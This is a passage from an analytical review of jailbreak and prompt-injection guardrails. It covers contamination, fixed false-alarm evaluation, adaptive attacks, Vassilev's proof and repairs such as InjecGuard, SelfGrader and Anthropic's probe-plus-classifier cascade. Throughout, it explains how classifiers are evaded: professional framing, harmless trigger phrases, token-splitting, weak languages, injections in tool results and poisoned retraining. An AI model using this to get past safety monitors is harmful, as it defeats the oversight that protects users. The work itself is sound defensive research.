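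Qwen3Guard did get worse on new attacks, since its detection rate fell by more than 50 points. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate hardly changed because it also missed most of the public attacks. Young's claim that every guardrail did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

The drops may come from contamination, which means training a model on prompts later used to test it. The guardrails that did best on public prompts dropped the most, as one would expect if they had trained on those prompts or similar ones. Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2 did not drop, though they should have if the new prompts had been harder for every guardrail.

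However, the new prompts also differ in style. The JailbreakBench prompts among the public ones are often plain requests for something harmful, while most of the new ones are framed as research or office work. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and the highest error rate, 96.8 percent across all the guardrails, was on 28 prompts framed as business requests. A guardrail that relies on alarming words would do badly on these even if it had never been trained on the public prompts. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests show that accuracy can fall sharply on a dataset left out of training, even without contamination.

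Some labels are also debatable. One of Young's new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider a reasonable question. The annotators agreed closely, but they may have applied the same strict standard.

Young acknowledges that the test can't prove contamination. To separate the explanations, testers could write new prompts in the public style and rewrite public prompts in the professional style. If detection fell on new prompts in the public style, the guardrails would probably have memorised the old ones. If it fell only when the style changed, they would more likely be using style as a shortcut. Young's test also used few new prompts, with a reported margin of error of 8.2 points. That is small compared with Qwen3Guard's drop but larger than some of the differences between guardrails.

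Consistency under one kind of change doesn't guarantee consistency under another. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point when Young changed its instructions, but it had the largest drop on new prompts. This doesn't fit Young's suggestion that stability under changed instructions may indicate how well a guardrail generalises.

### Comparing classifiers at a fixed false alarm rate

Another problem with Young's comparison is that the guardrails flagged very different shares of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged less than 3 percent of them, while Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged about 26 percent. Granite Guardian's higher detection rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag any prompt. Any classifier can lower its adversarial error by flagging more prompts, down to zero if it flags all of them.

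A fairer comparison gives every classifier the same false alarm rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the threshold from a sample C of harmless prompts. For a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is

τ = the score that a share α of the prompts in C exceed

For example, if α is 1 percent and there are 1,000 harmless prompts, only ten would score above the threshold. The testers then measure the detection rate separately for each type of attack, and check the false alarm rate on harmless prompts that were not used to set the threshold.

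AUC, which averages over all thresholds, can hide a complete failure at the threshold a service uses. Suppose every attack of a certain type scores higher than 94 percent of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6 percent. The AUC is 0.94, which looks excellent. But if the service permits a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold lies above all of these attacks and the classifier catches none of them, although it would catch them all at 7 percent.

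Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case much like this one. They tested four detectors, including a probe, that use a language model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve types of jailbreak. On Llama 2, one detector had an AUC of 0.942 for one type of jailbreak, but it caught only 11.4 percent of those attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4 percent. It caught all of them at a false alarm rate of 7.6 percent. When the false alarm rate was limited to 1 percent, no detector caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average over the twelve types, although average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

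A classifier's measured detection rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 percent false alarm rate on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. The probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8 percent of harmless prompts in one set of real conversations. When they reset the threshold using real prompts, the probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4 to 70.5 percent. Relying on the curated set would have led a developer to overestimate how many attacks the probe could catch at the intended false alarm rate.

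### Attackers who adapt

Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks without adapting them to their detectors, and they note that an attacker who did so would be a stronger threat. Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences.

A static test can't replace adaptive testing, because its texts don't change in response to the classifier. Suppose two classifiers each catch 95 percent of a fixed set of attacks. The first misses the other 5 percent but catches every possible rewording of the rest. The second lets through any request that contains a certain harmless phrase, which appears in only 5 percent of the test set. If an attacker can add that phrase to any request without changing its meaning, the second classifier's adversarial error is 100 percent, while the first's is still 5 percent.

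A static test also becomes less informative as developers use it. If a developer trains several versions of a guardrail and releases the one with the best score, that score may partly reflect features of the test that don't matter elsewhere. The score would then overstate how well the guardrail handles new attacks, even if no test prompt ever entered the training data.

A paired test can identify a feature that lowers detection, which gives an adaptive tester a starting point. But an adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on the classifier's vulnerability, because a better tester might succeed where this one failed. Its result is hard to interpret without details of the testers' effort, including what they could see and how many attempts they made. Cunningham and colleagues provide one of these details by reporting about 198,000 red-team attempts.

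### What Vassilev's proof does and doesn't show

No test can rule out every successful attack. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can provide a mathematical guarantee that every attack will fail. A journal published the proof in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev works, presented it as a reason to monitor and update guardrails continuously.

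The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns a checker C, which accepts a statement T only if it receives a valid proof p. For every checker, the theorem says, there is a true statement about the prompts a policy forbids that the checker can never verify:

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. Only finitely many computer programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is true.

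Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a very large n. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then outputs the corresponding prompt. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so it is much shorter than n bits. But this contradicts the verified statement that no program that short outputs the prompt. So the checker can never verify these statements when n is large enough, even though many of them are true.

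Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the argument. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block a prompt. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because it lets nothing harmful through, even though it is useless. Any proof that perfect protection is impossible must therefore also require the guardrail to allow harmless requests.

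*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes that requirement in a related result. It considers guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a program supplied by an AI agent. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both sound and complete if a program's behaviour is what makes it dangerous. This result is about programs, so it doesn't directly apply to chatbot requests. It also doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program but also blocks some safe ones.

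Vassilev's conclusion may still be true in practice, because the same request can be phrased in so many ways. But it doesn't establish how many evading prompts exist or how long it would take to find one. By this standard, a service that an attacker can evade in ten attempts is as imperfect as one that takes a million, although the second is far safer. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to evade a classifier, and tells NIST that the aim should be to make new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. The recommended approach combines constant red-teaming and updates with preparations to limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

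Biases make a classifier less robust by reducing the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. If exploiting a known bias raises the chance to 20 percent, the average falls to five.

However, updating a detector to catch one type of jailbreak can make it worse at catching others. One of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues studied compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of these with examples resembling one type of jailbreak. On Llama 3, detection of that type rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, detection of the targeted type fell from 43.8 to 32.4 percent, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. A developer who tested only the targeted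 type on Llama 3 would have seen only the improvement.

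## Which repairs reduce bias, and what they cost

The right repair for a bias depends on how much the developer knows about it. If the developer knows which feature misleads the classifier and can label it in the training data, adding the missing examples often works. Otherwise, this method is much less effective, and the developer may have to change the classifier's design.

### Balancing dialects in the training data

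Kim and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would remove the dialect bias they had found in image-generator filters. They retrained the small language model behind NSFW-T, one of those filters. They varied the share of prompts in standard American English but kept every training set at about 4,150 prompts. They compared three ways of training and repeated each setup with ten random seeds.

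In ordinary training, a group that makes up 0.05 percent of the data gets 0.05 percent of the weight in the average loss. With balanced batches, the data stays the same, but the program draws equally often from 12 groups (harmful and harmless prompts in each of six varieties of English). Each group then gets about 8.3 percent of the weight. Worst-group training also uses balanced batches, but it minimises the loss of the group where the classifier is doing worst:

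minimise over θ the maximum over g of L(θ, g)

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and L(θ, g) is its average loss on group g.

The last column of the table gives the average difference between the false alarm rate in a dialect and in standard English.

| Standard English in the training data | Training | Worst-group accuracy | False alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
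| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% | Worst-group | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| 17% (equal shares) | Ordinary | over 99.9% | 0.0 points |

The worst-group objective added almost nothing to the gains from balanced batches, so Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to balanced exposure to the dialects. But results varied so much between seeds that even the benefit of balanced batches is uncertain. Balanced batches narrowed the gap by 2.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points if the runs were independent.

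The evidence for adding data is much stronger. Ordinary training nearly closed the gap in a test where 1 percent of the training prompts (about 42) were in dialect. The sample didn't need to be balanced, which matters because Kim and colleagues call it practically infeasible to collect balanced safety data for marginalised dialects.

The test was probably too easy, though, because the harmful prompts came from a collection of risky image requests and the harmless ones from captions of ordinary photographs. Accuracy close to 100 percent suggests that the classifier could tell the two sources apart, a shortcut that would work in every dialect. Detection rates differed by at most 0.07 points between dialects and standard English, so the experiment shows a repair for false alarms but not for missed attacks. The test prompts were fixed, and no attacker adapted to the retrained filter.

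### Retraining on harmless trigger words

Li and Liu developed a repair for detectors that react to words common in prompt injections, which doesn't require a list of those words in advance. After training their detector, InjecGuard, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu added these sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

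The table shows the effect on sentences from NotInject, the paper's benchmark of harmless text with trigger words, and on ordinary harmless requests. The last column averages detection on two sets of real attacks. The "extra attacks" are the 435 injections in unusual formats that had worsened the bias.

| Training | NotInject flagged | Ordinary requests flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
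| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Extra attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Extra attacks, then fine-tuning on the new sentences | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| Extra attacks and new sentences, retrained from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Retraining from scratch cut false alarms on NotInject by almost two thirds and slightly raised detection. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the new sentences barely helped, so a quick update may not remove a bias the classifier has already learned.

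Li and Liu also tried an established method for discouraging shortcuts. It reduced false alarms on NotInject to 13.3 percent, but detection fell from 76.0 to 65.5 percent. The detector had evidently been using some of the same cues to catch real attacks. Training on harmless sentences with trigger words teaches it to use the rest of the text, while a method that only weakens the cue leaves it with less information for recognizing attacks.

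The repair would probably work less well elsewhere than it did on NotInject. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the benchmark and the new training sentences, by much the same procedure, so the detector could have learned to recognise that kind of sentence. False alarms on ordinary requests also fell, from 18.6 to 14.3 percent, which suggests that at least part of the benefit extends beyond NotInject.

The repair is also of limited use against evasion. Checking single tokens can't reveal a bias toward a phrase or a position in the prompt. The check finds only tokens that make harmless text look like an attack, whereas an attacker benefits from features that make an attack look harmless. InjecGuard still missed 22.6 percent of the attacks in these fixed tests, which didn't include attackers who adapted to it.

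### When the shortcut has no label

Fomin tried seven standard fixes on probes that did much worse on datasets left out of their training. Here the developer knows which dataset each text came from, but not which dataset features cause the probe's errors. The table gives the change in average accuracy on the left-out datasets.

| Fix | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
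| Weight texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 points |
| Use the square root of that weight | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance harmful and harmless texts | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Switch off 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 points |

None of these repairs came close to solving the problem. Fomin tested the first six on Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap to close was 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets with both labels.

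Reweighting probably failed on Fomin's datasets because it can't add missing examples. Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, and giving the Enron emails more or less weight doesn't produce harmful emails in the Enron style. The dataset left out for testing may also have a style that none of the others share. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every dialect had both harmful and harmless prompts, and the test used the same dialects.

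Removing the directions that identify the dataset made results worse because they also carry information about harm. Each text's activations form a list of numbers, h, and the fix replaces it with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets. The formula subtracts whatever part of h lies along those directions. Suppose the only datasets were AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, and Enron, which contains harmless emails. The direction that best separates them would reflect the layout of an email, but also the presence of a harmful request. Subtracting it would remove both.

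To check that the damage didn't come simply from having fewer numbers to work with, Fomin removed 16 random directions, which changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. But the overlap between the two kinds of information is a correlation, and Fomin doesn't claim to have shown how the probe uses it.

Changes on individual datasets were much larger than the average loss of 1.75 points. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose injections arrive in tool results. An attacker who could use either channel would choose tool results, where the repair had weakened detection. Training against a second classifier had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap.

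Other settings might work better, since Fomin did not search them exhaustively. Fomin also notes that a classifier could do well on the test, which measures performance on unfamiliar data, and still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. The more promising approach is to find the missing examples and add them, as Kale and Vishwanath did with clean versions of the same agent tasks.

Knowing which features are unstable can still help people review a classifier's decisions. Fomin multiplied each feature's contribution to a score by its retention, which plays down features that depend on one dataset. This changed the list of the 20 most influential features for 98.1 percent of 1,000 prompts. The adjustment changes the explanation a reviewer sees but not the verdict. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers find the new explanations more useful.

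### Training in 13 languages to cover 100

A developer who lacks labeled data in a language can try training on similar languages. *CREST* chooses these languages using XLM-R, an existing language model trained on text in 100 languages. The method translates one set of prompts into all 100, averages XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts for each language, and sorts the languages into eight clusters by similarity. It then picks one or two data-rich languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and trains a guardrail on a safety dataset machine-translated into them.

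The main test of transfer covered 11 languages with little data, none of them among the 13 in the training set. The larger version of the guardrail had an average F1 of 82.6 to 86.3 in these languages, compared with 86.3 in English. The smaller version, the only one with public weights, scored 77.7 to 85.7, compared with 83.7 in English. The gaps are small, but the test did not cover 76 of the 87 languages outside the training set.

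F1 can also make a gap look smaller than it is. When every text in a test is harmful, precision is always 100 percent, and the formula becomes

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the detection rate. On HarmBench, the smaller guardrail scored 80.9 in English and 70.9 in Thai. If the test contained only harmful requests, as HarmBench did in Fomin's study, those scores mean detection rates of about 68 and 55 percent. Such a test can't reveal false alarms either, since a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100.

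The evidence for choosing training languages by cluster is mixed. A guardrail trained only in Hindi averaged 86.3 on Indic languages, against 82.7 for one trained only in Chinese. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guardrail scored only slightly higher, at 85.8 against 85.1. Training in both languages gave the best average in each group, so for East and Southeast Asian languages, adding a second language mattered more than choosing the closer one.

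The larger concern is that machine translation produced both the training data and most of the tests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark that reflects local cultural norms, the smaller guardrail scored 69.4 and the larger one 56.8, while DuoGuard, another small multilingual guardrail, scored 76.6. A guardrail can evidently work well across translations of the same English prompts without learning what people in a particular place consider harmful. The main tests also used fixed prompts, so they don't measure how well the guardrail would perform against an attacker who looked for its weakest language.

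### Reading scores instead of written verdicts

Some repairs require no retraining. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model to grade requests from 0 to 100. It scores each request by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than using the single grade the model would write. Developers can adjust the threshold applied to this score.

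The model grades each request twice, once for how malicious it is (m) and once for how benign it is (b). The final score is

score = (m + 100 − b) / 2

and the guardrail blocks requests that score above 50. Suppose a harmless question with alarming vocabulary gets 70 for maliciousness and 80 for benignness. The maliciousness grade alone would block it, but the combined score is 45, so it passes.

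Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part of the design contributes. The second column of the table is the share of attacks that passed the guardrail, averaged over six types of jailbreak, and the third is the average false alarm rate.

| Version | Attacks that passed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full SelfGrader | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Maliciousness grade only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Benignness grade only | 48.5% | 0.2% |
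| No graded examples in the instructions | 70.3% | 0.7% |

With the benignness grade added, the guardrail let through slightly more attacks but raised far fewer false alarms. The graded examples, which show the model what each part of the scale means, matter even more to the design. Without them, the guardrail stopped fewer than a third of the attacks.

*SelfGrader* also includes a proof that the score stays within a certain distance of the correct one if the instructions contain enough good examples. One term in that distance is the model's error multiplied by 100. A model that misjudges requests in a particular dialect would have a large error on those requests, so the guarantee doesn't rule out bias.

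When attackers disturbed how a text splits into tokens, only 2.2 percent of their attacks got past the score, compared with 90.5 percent for Llama Guard. Without that disturbance, an average of 2.5 percent got past the score across the six main types of attack, but those were different attacks, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of splitting tokens differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, including one that adjusted its requests to get a favourable decision from the guardrail. None of its requests passed SelfGrader, while 47.1 percent passed Llama Guard. This is stronger evidence than a fixed test would provide, although an attack designed around SelfGrader's two grades might succeed more often.

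A language gap remained on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, where 11.8 percent passed, compared with at most 2 percent in each of the other five main tests. The model grades requests using what it learned in its original training, and changing how a developer reads its answer doesn't add knowledge of languages. The extra check took 0.77 seconds per request, almost as long as the 0.86 seconds the main model took to answer.

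### Checking the request and answer together

An answer that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous in light of the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this in an earlier Anthropic system, where one classifier read the request and another read only the answer. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request, then repeatedly checks the answer against it as the main model writes.

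Reading both texts took more compute. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The table gives each system's compute relative to the old system, the share of real traffic it would refuse, and the number of high-risk attacks that red-teamers found. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

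| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system costs far less than the others, and its false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05 percent, because the refused traffic also includes any harmful requests. But the false alarms may affect researchers more than other users, because in a separate comparison the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

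This is the most demanding adaptive test of any repair discussed here, because people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and could change their approach after each failure. But one success is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The red-teamers also faced different main models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

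Test results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the system with two fine-tuned classifiers. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find such attacks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's results come from the same red-teaming method that had missed this weakness.

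Developers can retrain a classifier when someone finds a new attack, but *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that automatic retraining on reported attacks can be contaminated.

### Layers that share a bias

A second classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 percent of attacks, and the service blocks a request if either flags it. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of attacks get through. If both learned the same shortcut and miss the same attacks, 10 percent still get through, even though the service is paying for a second classifier.

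When the probe in the final Anthropic system passes an exchange to the second classifier, the system combines the two scores as log-odds:

combined score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If a misleading feature lowers only the probe's score by 3, the combined score falls by 1.65, but if it lowers both scores by 3, the combined score falls by 3.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the probe's biases are independent of the classifiers'. The probe learned from the same exchanges as the classifiers, and another fine-tuned classifier supplied its training labels, so it could have learned that classifier's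 mistakes.

The probe's training addresses one source of bias by averaging the score at each point over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single alarming word doesn't block a whole answer. If one token scores +8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is well within the harmless range. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, this averaging helped the probe stop more attacks, especially when combined with a loss that gave more weight to the passages the probe scored as most harmful.

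Classifiers designed for different purposes can have very different weaknesses. Fomin compared Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and a probe, using a strict threshold for the probe and leaving each test dataset out of its training:

| Type of text | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
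| Injections in outside content | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

A service that blocked every text flagged by any of the three would catch at least as large a share of each type of attack as the best of them does alone, including at least 97.4 percent of the harmful requests and all the attempts at password extraction. Its false alarm rate would be between 3.7 and 7.1 percent, depending on how much the three's false alarms overlapped. It would block about 3,700 to 7,000 of the 99,000 harmless requests in the report's first example.
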